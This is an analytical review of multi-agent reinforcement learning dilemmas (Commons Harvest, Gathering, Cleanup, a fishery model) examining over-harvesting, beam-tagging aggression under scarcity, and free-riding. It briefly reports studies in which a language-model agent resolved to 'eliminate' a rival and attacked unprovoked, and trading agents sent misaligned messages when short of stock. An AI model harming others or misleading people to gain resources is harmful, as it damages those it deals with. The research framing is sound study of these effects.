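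Adding agents had a milder effect in Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), where thousands of simulated foragers evolved with no reward function. Foragers that kept their energy up reproduced, with small mutations, and those that ran out of energy died. In later tests, some of the evolved foragers left food uneaten when they were alone and food was plentiful. When the test allowed reproduction and newcomers appeared after 20 steps, consumption per forager rose, then fell again as the foragers spread out and stayed near food without eating it. Here, too, how foragers behaved alone was a poor guide to how they behaved in a group, but only for a while. The evidence comes mostly from one simulated world, and three of the five worlds that the team started had collapsed after several generations.

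### Adding agents one at a time

Willis and colleagues avoided the problem of the two maps. They used Commons Harvest, the Melting Pot version of the orchard, which has four large and two small patches of apples. The more apples remain in a patch, the faster it regrows, and an empty patch never recovers.

Willis and colleagues trained a single agent for 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps each, added a second agent, trained both for another 9,000 episodes, and continued in this way up to seven agents. Each agent had its own network and its own reward. The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a policy directly in small steps instead of estimating the value of each action. They repeated the whole procedure five times, each with a different random seed.

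The total harvest was highest with one agent. With two to four agents, all five runs still produced good results for the group. With five to seven, performance collapsed because the agents quickly ate every apple and nothing could grow back. At first, over-harvesting raised an agent's own return, but once all the agents did it, they were all worse off.

The solo baseline was therefore a fairly good predictor for groups of up to four agents, but a poor one for larger groups. An experimenter who compared only solo and three-agent runs would have concluded that adding agents did little harm.

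However, training time increased along with group size. The group trained for another 9,000 episodes with each new agent, so the group of five included agents that had trained for longer than any agent in the group of four. A group of four might also have collapsed if it had kept training. The obvious control is to keep the group at four for as long as the later stages lasted.

In a second experiment, Willis and colleagues put together seven agents that had only learned to harvest alone, with no intermediate stages. With individual rewards, these agents also failed to settle on cooperative behaviour, so the failure can occur even when agents are not added gradually.

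One agent alone collected much more than seven together. Even after Willis and colleagues made the seven share their rewards, which ended the over-harvesting, the group still collected less than the single agent. With equal sharing, each of the seven would have earned more if six had stood idle in an empty corner while the seventh picked apples. Willis and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating independent learners, which is a separate problem from greed.

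### The arithmetic of shared cost

Willis and colleagues explain the collapse by the same economic argument. If an apple is worth 1 to its taker and costs the group $c$ apples in later harvests, discounted to the present, and $N$ agents share that cost equally, the taker bears $c/N$. Holding back pays only if

$$\frac{c}{N} > 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad N < c$$

With an illustrative $c$ of 4.5, the taker's share is as follows.

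| Number of agents | Taker's share of the cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | Leave the apple |
| 2 | 2.25 | Leave the apple |
| 3 | 1.50 | Leave the apple |
| 4 | 1.13 | Leave the apple |
| 5 | 0.90 | Take the apple |
| 6 | 0.75 | Take the apple |
| 7 | 0.64 | Take the apple |

Restraint stops benefiting an agent when the group grows from four to five, which is also where the runs collapsed. But Willis and colleagues did not measure $c$. Any value between 4 and 5 would produce the same threshold, and choosing one after seeing the results fits the data without predicting them. To make a prediction, an experimenter would have to estimate $c$ first, for example by deleting one apple during a lone agent's episode and comparing the later harvest with that of an otherwise identical episode.

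Such an experiment would probably yield many values of $c$. In the orchard of Perolat and colleagues, when the number of apples near an empty spot drops from five to four, the spot regrows half as fast. A drop from three to two makes it regrow one-fifth as fast, and a drop from one to none stops regrowth. Taking the first apples from a full patch therefore reduces the group's later harvest only a little, while taking the last one can eliminate everything the patch would have produced. Even an agent that would lose only a twelfth of the later apples should leave the last one if it would lead to more than twelve others.

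An agent benefits from leaving the last apple in a patch only if its co-players leave it too. If another agent is about to take the apple, the patch is lost anyway, and the first agent loses almost nothing by taking it sooner. This is fear in the sense used in earlier sections. Each greedy agent weakens the others' reason to hold back, which would make a sudden collapse more likely than a gradual decline. The jump between four and five agents is consistent with this, but five runs of one game are weak evidence.

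Two agents can deplete an orchard if neither restrains its harvesting. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports payoffs from a two-agent version of the game. Agents that left each other alone and sometimes waited for regrowth earned about 0.3 each per step, while agents that stunned each other and took every apple earned about 0.06. The shared-cost calculation only addresses whether such behaviour increases an agent's reward, so it cannot tell us whether two agents are able to deplete the orchard.

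A group may be able to absorb one greedy agent without harm, but the same policy can be catastrophic if every agent follows it. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) therefore includes a test for such policies.

### More agents or weaker incentives?

Adding agents to a fixed map reduces each agent's share of the loss from overharvesting, but it also means more agents harvest the same number of apples. The extra harvesting could deplete the orchard even if every agent's incentive stayed the same.

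A simulated fishery helps to separate the two. In the model of Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, each of $N$ agents chooses how hard to fish, from 0 to 1. The catch is proportional to the total effort and to the number of fish. Let $S_{eq}$ be the level at which the stock settles if nobody fishes. If everyone fishes at full effort, the group takes a share $\alpha = N/(2S_{eq})$ of the fish at each step. When few fish are left, those that escape multiply by a factor of $e^r$ per step, where $r$ is the growth rate. The stock survives if the escapees more than replace the catch:

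$$(1-\alpha)\,e^r > 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad S_{eq} > \frac{e^r N}{2(e^r - 1)}$$

At $r = 1$, the threshold is a natural stock of about 0.79 per agent, so twelve agents need about 9.5. If the natural stock is 0.5 per agent or less, fishing at full effort empties the water in a single step. A forecaster can work out on paper, before training anything, when greed is harmless, but this calculation doesn't predict whether the agents will be greedy.

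Danassis and colleagues then trained groups of 2 to 64 agents, increasing the natural fish stock in proportion to group size. Larger groups still needed more fish per agent to avoid depletion, so the problem was not only too many harvesters for too few fish. Without intervention, groups of 32 and 64 agents avoided depletion only when the stock was large enough to survive, or nearly survive, fishing at full effort.

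The shared-cost argument implies this, but it isn't the only explanation. Danassis and colleagues emphasise how difficult it is to learn when all the agents experiment and change their policies at the same time. In a scarce environment, a few badly timed experiments can wipe out the stock, and a larger group has more agents experimenting. When the team added a common periodic signal, like a calendar, the agents learned to take turns and could sustain scarcer stocks. The signal changed neither the rewards nor the rules of the fishery, so at least some of the depletion was a failure to coordinate, which a calculation of one agent's gains and losses would not have revealed.

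Equilibrium theory doesn't always predict complete depletion. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) analyses a model in which several populations draw on one resource, with a decision-maker acting for each. The resource level at the symmetric equilibrium falls as the number of populations grows, but under some conditions it never reaches zero. A forecaster who doesn't know the details of the environment can therefore say that more harvesters will mean a smaller stock, but not that the stock will run out.

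### Recovery through conflict

The orchard began to recover when the agents started using the beam again. Perolat and colleagues report that agents first tagged one another when apples were very scarce, since a rival in a time-out couldn't compete for them. Over time, the agents gradually began tagging when apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell steadily while the harvest and its sustainability rose.

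Their explanation is that tagging reduces the number of agents harvesting. The remaining agents can then harvest freely with less risk of exhausting the apples, so the orchard can recover without any agent learning restraint. As an illustration rather than a measurement, keeping half of the twelve agents out of play on average would take 240 hits in a 1,000-step episode, or roughly one every four steps.

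With the beam disabled, agents trained in the same way harvested much less sustainably and often depleted the orchard before the end of the episode. This is good evidence that tagging caused the recovery, because nothing else differed between the two experiments. It is weaker evidence that tagging worked by reducing the number of active agents, since tagging might also have worked by keeping agents away from one another's patches. Removing agents at random for the same number of steps would test whether having fewer active agents is enough for the orchard to recover.

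The incentive to tag changed during training, although the reward for an apple did not. In the Schelling diagrams from the previous section, an agent that gave up tagging at episode 500 lowered everyone else's returns. Taggers were then in effect providing a public good, because they spent time thinning out the crowd and everyone else benefited. By episode 3,000, tagging was always the better choice for an individual, so the only equilibrium between the two policies was for all twelve agents to tag, although five taggers would have been best for the group. The group had escaped over-harvesting but now faced a different dilemma, in which agents fought too much.

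Perolat and colleagues write that the solution "was not assumed", which means that they didn't build it into the agents. That is a weaker claim than saying the recovery was unpredictable. A careful reader of the rules could have noticed that time-outs reduce the number of harvesters and that fewer harvesters might save the orchard. Foreseeing that agents would learn to tag often enough would have been harder. A hit earns nothing directly, takes time and partly benefits others, so a forecaster might reasonably have expected too little tagging instead of too much. The equilibrium in which everyone tags doesn't count as a forecast, because its payoffs came from group training. Perolat and colleagues offer no earlier prediction of the recovery, and in their experiment it belongs to the fourth kind of outcome, which people discover only by training the group.

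Later experiments suggest that the recovery is less reliable than the depletion. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced both with deep Q-networks, the learner used in the original experiment, though in a single run. When they trained agents with PPO on the same reward, the agents over-harvested and never recovered, even with prolonged training.

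Learners of the original type may not recover either. In a baseline experiment in *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026), ten agents with deep Q-networks and a time-out beam played another version of the game for 10,000 episodes. The average return per agent peaked near 67 early in training and then fell to about 50. The average time at which agents collected their apples fell from about step 480 to step 260. The harvest had not recovered by the end, more than 8,000 episodes after the original agents had begun to recover. Wu and Silva's agents saw only five squares in each direction and used a different network, and either difference could be the reason. I would be wary of assuming that the third phase occurs in all such games.

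Fighting doesn't always help. In the two-agent payoffs above, the orchard was stripped when both agents stunned each other. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports that one group of agents with a social-preference term in their rewards collapsed into beam fights during a long training run.

Groups can also recover without fighting. Ritz, Ratke and colleagues, in *A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two simulated predators to hunt prey that reproduced only when no predator was near. The predators hunted poorly at first, then became good enough to kill all the prey, and finally learned to slow down and keep a herd of about two. They could not stun each other in this experiment. In other runs where they could, Ritz and colleagues expected more stunning when prey was scarce but found no significant link.

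Training goes through phases like the three in the orchard, but the group recovers for a different reason. With two predators, each bears about half the loss from killing the last prey, so restraint is easier to explain than it would be with twelve. A curve that dips and recovers therefore doesn't show how a group recovered, and the experimenter also needs a measure of conflict, such as peace.

### Territory and inequality

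An agent that controls a patch alone bears the whole loss from over-harvesting it, so $N$ falls to 1 in the shared-loss calculation. Economists therefore expect a resource with a single owner to last longer than one open to all.

In one experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. In repeated runs, the armed agent stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, drove them away and generally kept a healthy stock of apples inside its territory. It also earned more than the unarmed agents, which depleted most of the rest of the map. All twelve had the same reward function, but the armed agent harvested sustainably because it could keep the others out.

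Equilibrium reasoning predicts this outcome reasonably well if the armed agent can learn to guard a territory. Perolat and colleagues cite human precedents, including fisheries that people have divided into territories and a laboratory experiment in which participants did the same with a simulated commons.

In the next experiment, all twelve agents could tag, and the maps differed in how easily agents could keep others out. Three maps had identical arrangements of apples. The first had four walled regions with one entrance each, the second had two more entrances to each region, and the third had no inner walls. A fourth map had one entrance per region, but the apples in one region were closer together and so grew back faster.

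Returns became more unequal as regions became easier to defend. The first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the rewards for a long time. To see whether such a lead lasted, Perolat and colleagues picked the agent that had earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes and followed its later returns. Only the later returns are informative, because the agent was chosen for its early lead. The leader had no lasting advantage when there were extra entrances or no walls. Its lead eventually disappeared when the regions were equal and had single entrances. The other agents never caught up on the map with one richer region.

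Someone looking at the maps could have guessed that walls would increase inequality, but could not have predicted the winner from the training objective, because all twelve agents had the same one. The agent that happened to learn first got ahead, and whether it stayed ahead depended on the map.

Later versions of the game include these conditions. The collection by Guo and colleagues has an open orchard, a closed one with two rooms that have one entrance each, and a "partnership" version in which each room has two entrances and needs two defenders. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes the partnership version as a test of whether agents can learn to trust a partner both to guard the room and to harvest sustainably. Two partners who share a room each bear half the loss from over-harvesting. With the illustrative loss of 4.5 apples, each would still gain more by holding back, as long as the other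 does too and they can keep everyone else out.

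## Testing for aggression by varying scarcity

Tagging in the orchard also reduced the number of active harvesters, which gave the apples time to regrow, so it is hard to tell how much of the fighting came from competition for food. Gathering, an earlier and simpler game, avoids this problem because its apples regrow after a fixed time no matter how many the agents pick. Leibo and colleagues used it to test whether agents would fight when apples were scarce and leave each other alone when they were plentiful, with the reward unchanged.

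### The game and its two settings

Two agents share a grid. Picking an apple earns 1 point, and the apple then disappears for a set number of steps. The actions are the same as in the orchard, but here the beam must hit an agent twice to remove it for a set time. Again, a hit itself brings no reward or penalty, so an agent's only reason to hit the other is to have the apples to itself for a while.

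Each agent sees a colour image of the 15 squares ahead of it and 10 to either side. Its own figure appears in blue and its rival's in red. Its network has two hidden layers of 32 units. Training ran for 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps.

Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples take to respawn and how long a tagged agent stays out of the game. Apples are scarcer when they take longer to respawn. The paper calls the removal time "conflict-cost", which is a little misleading because the removal penalizes the target, not the shooter.

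They measured aggression as the number of times agents fired their beams divided by the time both agents were in play.

Agents fired more often when apples were slow to return or removals were long. Longer removals encouraged fighting rather than deterring it, because they gave the shooter more time alone with the apples.

The differences between settings appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where beam use changed later, it almost always rose. An experimenter who stopped early would therefore have found the correct direction of the difference in Gathering, but not in the orchard, where tagging began late in training.

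### When tagging pays

A rough calculation shows why both settings matter. Let $g$ be the number of apples that grow back per step, $h$ the most that one agent can pick per step, $L$ the removal time, and $a$ the number of steps an agent spends aiming and firing. Two peaceful agents each pick $\min(h, g/2)$ per step, and an agent alone picks $\min(h, g)$. If an agent picks nothing while it aims, tagging a peaceful rival pays when

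$$L\,\bigl[\min(h,g) - \min(h,g/2)\bigr] > a\,\min(h,g/2)$$

The left side is the extra harvest while the rival is absent, and the right side is the harvest lost while aiming. The table uses the invented values $h = 0.5$, $L = 25$ and $a = 10$.

| Apples regrown per step ($g$) | Harvest per step, sharing | Harvest per step, alone | Gained during removal | Lost while aiming | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
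| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 1.00 | +1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 6.25 | 2.50 | +3.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 3.00 | +2.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 4.00 | −1.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 5.00 | −5.00 |

As $g$ rises above 0.5, apples regrow faster than one agent can eat them, and the gain from a rival's absence shrinks. At 1.0 there is no gain, because each agent already eats as fast as it can with the other present. Leibo and colleagues give much the same explanation for why even their most far-sighted agents did not learn to fight when apples were very abundant.

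The inequality simplifies to two conditions:

$$L > a \quad \text{and} \quad g < \frac{2hL}{L+a}$$

With these numbers, tagging is worthwhile when fewer than about 0.71 apples regrow per step. Increasing the removal time from 25 to 100 steps raises this threshold to 0.91. (Discounting at 0.99 per step lowers the first threshold only slightly, to about 0.68.) Scarcer apples and longer removals therefore both encourage fighting, as they did in the experiment.

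The calculation is less accurate when apples are very scarce. An agent with few apples to pick spends much of its time waiting, and it can aim while it waits, so aiming loses it almost no harvest. The smaller net gain in the table at 0.2 than at 0.5 therefore may not mean less fighting.

### Why fighting back beats passivity

To find out what kind of dilemma the agents faced, Leibo and colleagues estimated an empirical payoff matrix for each combination of apple scarcity and removal time. They took the peaceful policies from agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and the aggressive ones from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals. Some combinations produced no dilemma. Most of the others produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both greed and fear are reasons to defect.

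The greed is the gain in the table above. The fear is less obvious. A passive agent with an aggressive rival never gets time alone with the apples. Two aggressive agents waste a lot of time shooting at each other, but they usually tag each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples.

This happens with the same invented numbers when 0.6 apples regrow per step. A cycle lasts 35 steps, 10 for aiming and 25 for the removal. If only one agent tags, its target picks 5 apples during the aiming, and the tagger picks 12.5 during the removal. If both tag, neither picks apples during the aiming, the winner picks 12.5 during the removal, and they take turns winning.

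| Apples per cycle for the row agent | Rival peaceful | Rival tags |
|---|---|---|
| Agent peaceful | 10.5 | 5 |
| Agent tags | 12.5 | 6.25 |

Whatever its rival does, an agent gets more by tagging, yet both agents would get more if neither tagged than if both did. With 1.0 apples regrown per step, the payoff for mutual peace rises to 17.5 and the other three payoffs stay the same. An agent then has no reason to attack a peaceful rival but still does slightly better by fighting an aggressive one, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. In this simple model, plentiful apples remove greed, but fear remains as long as tagging removes a rival for more than twice as long as it takes to aim.

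The result also depends on whether two agents can tag each other in the same step. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes a version of the game, with regrowth like the orchard's, that allowed this. The agents learned to lock each other out, and neither could collect anything, so the researchers disallowed simultaneous tagging. In the table above, a permanent lockout would lower the payoff for mutual tagging from 6.25 to 0. Passivity would then be the better reply to an aggressor, and the game would be Chicken.

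Leibo and colleagues' estimate of the fear has a weakness. Their peaceful agents learned in settings where rivals rarely attacked, so they had little practice at dodging, which may explain some of their losses against aggressive rivals. An agent that had learned to dodge without shooting back might have done better.

### Could anyone have predicted it?

The reward function was the same at every setting, but the agents fought at some settings and not at others. It gave 1 point per apple and had no term for harming a rival or for avoiding harm, so no one could have predicted from it alone where the agents would fight. Harming rivals became a useful way to earn that reward when apples reappeared slowly and agents had a beam that could remove competitors.

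A solo baseline can't show this, because a lone agent has nobody to tag and gains nothing by firing, whether apples are scarce or plentiful. The baseline does measure how fast one agent can eat, which is one of the numbers used in the calculation above. An experimenter could estimate the aiming time by training an agent against a scripted target.

Before training any agents, a forecaster could use those two numbers to estimate the point at which tagging starts to increase an agent's reward. Leibo and colleagues also suggest that they expected this pattern. So the direction of the effect is a fair example of the third kind of prediction, which comes from equilibrium analysis of the reward and the environment together.

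The amount of tagging is harder to predict. An agent gets no reward for firing or for the first hit, and it benefits from the second hit only as it collects the extra apples. The calculation can show that tagging would increase an agent's reward, but not that an agent exploring at random will learn this. It also doesn't explain why agents with plentiful apples learned to leave each other alone if mutual fighting was also an equilibrium, as it was in the simple model. Perhaps agents acting at random rarely removed each other, so they had little to fight back against early in training. Finding out which equilibrium the agents reach requires training them together.

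### Counting shots

Leibo and colleagues describe beam use as a proxy for the tendency to defect. The proxy is imperfect because it counts shots instead of hits, so an agent with poor aim may fire more often than a skilled one and do less damage.

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025), large populations of agents evolved without a reward function. Agents could attack others and eat the resources left by the dead. Populations with vision attacked less often than blind ones, but about 75% of the sighted agents' attacks killed, so a count of attacks alone would have made them look simply more peaceful.

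Scarcity could also raise beam use even if tagging had no benefit. An agent with no apples to pick loses nothing by firing, so it might fire more because it has more idle time. But beam use also rose when tagged agents were removed for longer, although apples respawned at the same rate, which is evidence that idle time isn't the whole explanation. A better control would be a beam that looks the same but removes nobody. If agents fired it as often as the real one when apples were scarce, the original result would be weak evidence of aggression.

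Dividing by the time that both agents are in play is also a problem unless the count excludes shots fired while the rival is away. Whether it does is unclear from the description of the measure. Suppose an agent is in play for 600 steps, shares 200 of them with its rival, and fires at random in 1% of its steps. Counting all 6 shots but dividing by 200 steps would give a rate of 3%, three times the true rate. Longer removals would inflate the figure further, which would weaken the evidence from removal time.

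Shot counts from different versions of the game are not comparable either. In the harvesting game of *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), the beam reaches only three squares, and an agent must wait four steps between shots. Hits, removals and the peace measure described earlier would be easier to compare.

### The word "aggression"

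Critics can also object that "aggression" implies a wish to do harm. Leibo and colleagues define it by behaviour, using the word for policies that frequently try to tag a rival. But the same paper describes agents learning to implement their "strategic intentions", which suggests more than the experiment can show. A deep Q-network agent fires when it estimates that firing will bring more future reward than any other action. The rival's losses affect that estimate only through the apples they free up.

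Leibo and colleagues are cautious about comparisons with people, writing that their model covers only cooperation that arises "by habit", as opposed to conscious deliberation. In their less careful public summary, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) liken the trained agents to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economic theory. But agents that never reason about how their rival is learning are closer to creatures of habit.

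Word choice also changes how the same action sounds. Perolat and colleagues call it a "time-out beam", and Guo and colleagues describe agents that use a beam to defend a room full of apples. An agent that guards a room and an agent that ambushes a rival may fire equally often, so telling them apart would require a record of where the agents stood and who approached whom.

Agents built on language models at least give reasons for their actions. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), the instructions to one group of agents emphasised their own survival and reproduction but did not tell them to attack one another. In a run with scarce resources, one of these agents wrote that another of its type would compete with it and that it "must eliminate" that agent first. It then attacked without provocation. Written reasoning may not reveal the actual cause of an action, but it is a kind of evidence that Gathering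 can't provide.

Using "aggression" in its behavioural sense seems defensible to me, provided that nobody takes it as a claim about motives. The results suggest that the agents harmed each other as a means to an end, because they largely stopped when it no longer brought them apples. "Tagging" describes the same behaviour without implying a motive.

### Did the effect hold up?

Two small networks in a grid world are thin evidence for a general link between scarcity and conflict, and few later experiments repeat the test. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) rebuilt Gathering with a different learning algorithm. They cite the scarcity result, but they made agents more or less cooperative by changing how much weight each agent gave to the other's reward, so their experiments don't test scarcity. The collection by Guo and colleagues doesn't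 test it either, since its nine environments don't include Gathering.

*Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (Khan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to confirming this, though it uses a different game. It placed either 230 or 630 agents in a world with 160 pieces of food. The paper reports that with 230 agents, the agents gathered food without killing one another, and 227 survived on average. With 630 agents, only 490 survived. Those near the food rushed towards it, while those further away started killing.

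The scarcity account predicts this result, but the larger group was more crowded as well as hungrier, so crowding may have contributed. All the agents also shared one centrally trained policy, so they did not learn independently. A more serious problem is that the paper states in one place that killing earns a reward and in others that it brings a small penalty. A reward would give agents a reason to kill even without scarcity.

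Two results from the previous section complicate the link between scarcity and aggression. Ritz and colleagues found no significant link between scarce prey and stunning, and agents in the orchard eventually tagged each other when food was plentiful too.

Larger groups also weaken the motive to tag. When apples are scarce and $N$ agents share them equally, removing one rival raises everyone else's share from $g/N$ to $g/(N-1)$. The condition $L > a$ then becomes

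$$L > a(N-1)$$

In a group of ten with a removal time of 25 steps, an agent gains from tagging another only if aiming and firing take fewer than three steps, because most of the benefit goes to the eight bystanders.

Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, used these values in a version of Gathering with ten agents. The agents all ran the same program instead of trained networks. Language models wrote this program and revised it over three rounds. The models wrote elaborate combat routines in at least some runs when they were given only the average reward. When they were also given measures such as equality and peace, they wrote a program that divided the map into territories and never fired.

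Since every agent ran the same program, none could gain an advantage over the others by fighting. Scarcity therefore explains the combat routines poorly, and they more likely come from associations the models already had with such games. The instructions also described the beam and provided ready-made functions for aiming it. Gallego kept the apples' respawn time at 25 steps throughout, so the experiment can't show whether scarcer apples would have led to more combat.

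Weak evidence suggests a related effect among language-model agents that trade with one another. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that agents low on stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned message. When other models judged the messages, the odds ratio fell to between 1.3 and 1.4, and the uncertainty ranges included no effect. The researchers relied on shortages that happened to arise and did not vary the supply, so a third factor might explain both the shortages and the messages. They also can't tell whether the agents misled others to obtain goods or merely skipped checks under pressure.

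None of these teams varied both respawn time and removal time, as the original experiment did. Repeating that experiment would take little compute today. HumanCompatibleAI's *multi-agent*, a free environment similar to Gathering, comes with a learning agent that can be retrained in a couple of minutes. A useful repetition would train many pairs at each setting, count removals as well as shots, and include the harmless beam.

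## Telling free-riding from a failure to learn

In the orchard and in Gathering, agents harmed one another through actions such as picking too fast or firing a beam. In a public good game, the group suffers because too few agents do the shared work, and inaction is harder to explain. An agent that never cleans a shared river may be free-riding, or it may never have learned that a clean river makes apples grow. Its behavior looks the same in both cases, but free-riding calls for different incentives, while a failure to learn calls for better training.

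### The river and the apples

Cleanup, a public goods game by Hughes and colleagues, has five agents, a field of apples and a river some distance away. Eating an apple earns 1 point. At each step, new waste appears in the river with a probability of 50%, until waste covers 40% of the river and apples stop growing. Each episode begins with waste just above that level, so the agents have no apples to eat until at least one of them cleans the river.

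Every agent has a cleaning beam and a fining beam. Removing waste with the cleaning beam earns no reward. When the fining beam hits another agent, the user loses 1 point and the target loses 50. If it misses, the user loses nothing.

The paper gives two conflicting rules for how apples grow. According to the main text, growth slows linearly as waste builds up. The appendix gives the probability of a new apple as $0.125x$, where $x$ is the river's saturation with waste, so apples would grow fastest in the dirtiest river. The main text has to be right, or there would be no reason to clean. If $w$ is the share of the river that waste covers, a formula that fits it is

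$$p = 0.125\left(1 - \frac{w}{0.4}\right) \quad \text{for } w \le 0.4$$

This is a reconstruction, and anyone who replicates the game should take the rate from the code.

Hughes and colleagues trained the agents with A3C, an actor-critic method. One part of the network chooses actions and another estimates the expected return. Training makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the estimate. Agents rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves failed to reach good outcomes for the group.

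Later learners also did badly. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, five agents trained with PPO on their own rewards collected a total of 248 apples per episode, while the most productive groups with a social term in their rewards collected more than 1,500. The 95% interval was 248 ± 198 over eight runs, so some groups must have done far better than others. This spread suggests that it also mattered whether a group happened to discover cleaning, since poor incentives alone would be expected to make the runs fail in much the same way.

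### Why an agent might not clean

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent misses out on 5 apples while it is away cleaning, and that its cleaning makes 15 more grow. If five agents share the new apples equally, the cleaner gets 3 and ends up 2 apples worse off, although the group gains 10. A self-interested agent that has learned this will stay in the field and leave the cleaning to others.

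But the cleaner gives up 5 apples by making the trip only if there are apples to pick. When the river is full of waste, the field is bare, so the cleaner gives up nothing. Its 3 apples may arrive 100 steps later on average, which reduces their value to about 1.1 at a discount factor of 0.99, but that is still more than nothing. A self-interested agent that understood the game would therefore clean a filthy river and stop once apples were growing again.

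So Cleanup has greed but little or no fear. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) interprets the Schelling diagram of Hughes and colleagues this way, and finds the same incentives among people who played the game. But the argument assumes that one cleaner can bring some apples back. In the seven-agent version of Willis and colleagues, at least two agents must clean at the same time to reduce pollution, so an agent that cleans alone may bring back no apples.

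The other explanation is temporal credit assignment, which *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) defines as the difficulty of determining which actions are responsible for a reward. A chess player who wins receives the reward after the last move, although earlier moves also contributed to the win. In Cleanup, an agent that cleans has to fire at the waste, walk back to the field and find an apple before it gets a reward. Its most recent actions are then steps through the field. A co-player may also have done the cleaning that made the apple grow, and an agent that never left the field would get the same reward for eating it.

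Several experiments can help to separate the two explanations.

| Experiment | Result if agents free-ride | Result if agents haven't learned |
|---|---|---|
| Train one agent alone | It cleans | It doesn't clean |
| Put together agents that already know how to clean | They clean less than the group needs | They keep the river clean |
| Reward every agent for the group's total | Cleaning rises | Cleaning may stay low |
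| Change when feedback arrives, but not how much | Little changes | Cleaning changes |

### Agents alone and agents with experience

A solo baseline can help tell free-riding from a failure to learn, because a lone agent has nobody to free-ride on. In Cleanup, however, a lone agent can also fail because the task is too much for one agent. Willis and colleagues found that at the default settings of their version, pollution builds up faster than one agent can remove it. Even an agent that had learned exactly how the river works would get little or no reward, so its failure to clean would not prove either free-riding or a learning problem.

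They solved this by scaling the growth of both apples and pollution to the number of agents, so a lone agent faced one-seventh of the usual rates. Learning was still so difficult that they made the game easier while they tuned the training settings. They capped pollution at 40%, so that any cleaning made some apples appear, rather than only many steps of it. These agents had no one to free-ride on, so their trouble is good evidence that cleaning is hard to discover.

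Willis and colleagues then started their groups from the best of these solo policies, so every agent could already clean and harvest. As in Commons Harvest, they added agents one at a time, up to seven, with individual rewards. In a recording from the end of this stage, three agents clean the river at the start of the episode, leave for the field as soon as apples appear, and return only when pollution has again stopped apples from growing.

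This is very close to what the calculation above predicts for agents that understand the game and care only about their own apples. It is also the clearest case of free-riding in Cleanup, because the agents had shown they could clean. Agents trained with shared rewards typically began cleaning at a lower level of pollution. Both kinds of agent cleaned, so checking only whether an agent ever cleans would not have revealed the difference.

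Knowing the rules isn't enough for language models either. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five agents a version of Cleanup in which they had to discover which combinations of tools removed which waste. The agents made nearly all their discoveries in the first two of five trials. For several models, the average return peaked in the second trial and then drifted down, although the measure of rule discovery showed no important forgetting. Cleaning also became concentrated among fewer agents. This could be free-riding or a sensible division of labour, since agents can specialise in different tools. Measuring the group's total cleaning would help distinguish the two, because a division of labour gives no reason to expect the total to fall.

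### Sharing the reward

If every agent receives the group's average reward, none of them gains by leaving the work to others. Willis and colleagues tried this with seven agents that had previously only played alone. The group settled on cooperation with the team reward but not with individual rewards. The agents started with the same skills in both cases, so most of the difference probably comes from incentives.

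The result is much harder to interpret with untrained agents, because a team reward also changes the feedback. A cleaner with an individual reward has to walk back to the field before it can find out that apples have grown, but a cleaner with a team reward gets a signal as soon as anyone eats one. An increase in cleaning could therefore come from better incentives or from faster feedback.

A team reward can also make learning harder. Each agent receives points unrelated to what it just did, and an agent that stands still while its co-players collect apples gets the same points as they do. Such an agent may never learn to contribute, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. Hughes and colleagues gave this as a reason not to train agents on the group's total reward, and noted that these misleading rewards become a bigger problem as the group grows.

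*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference* compares two-agent groups in a difficult version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam fails half the time. An agent counts as a cleaner if it uses the beam at least 50 times per episode.

| Reward | Runs with one cleaner | Runs with two cleaners | Apples per step | Steps spent cleaning, both agents together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own apples | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
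| Average of both agents | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

A split between one agent that cleans and one that does not is not evidence of a selfish motive, even though it looks like free-riding. The split appeared with individual rewards, but it also appeared in every run with a team reward, where free-riding brings no advantage.

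The second agent was not literally lazy either, since it picked almost all the apples. The pair spent nearly as much time cleaning as the third group did, but still collected about 42% less because of how they organised the work. It is therefore better to count the waste that agents remove, as Hughes and colleagues and Guo and colleagues do, than to count how often they fire the beam.

### Inequity aversion

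Hughes and colleagues used a model of fairness instead of a team reward. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had published the model in 1999 to explain why people in experiments often give up money to avoid unequal outcomes. In it, a person's utility is their own payoff minus penalties for earning less than others and for earning more.

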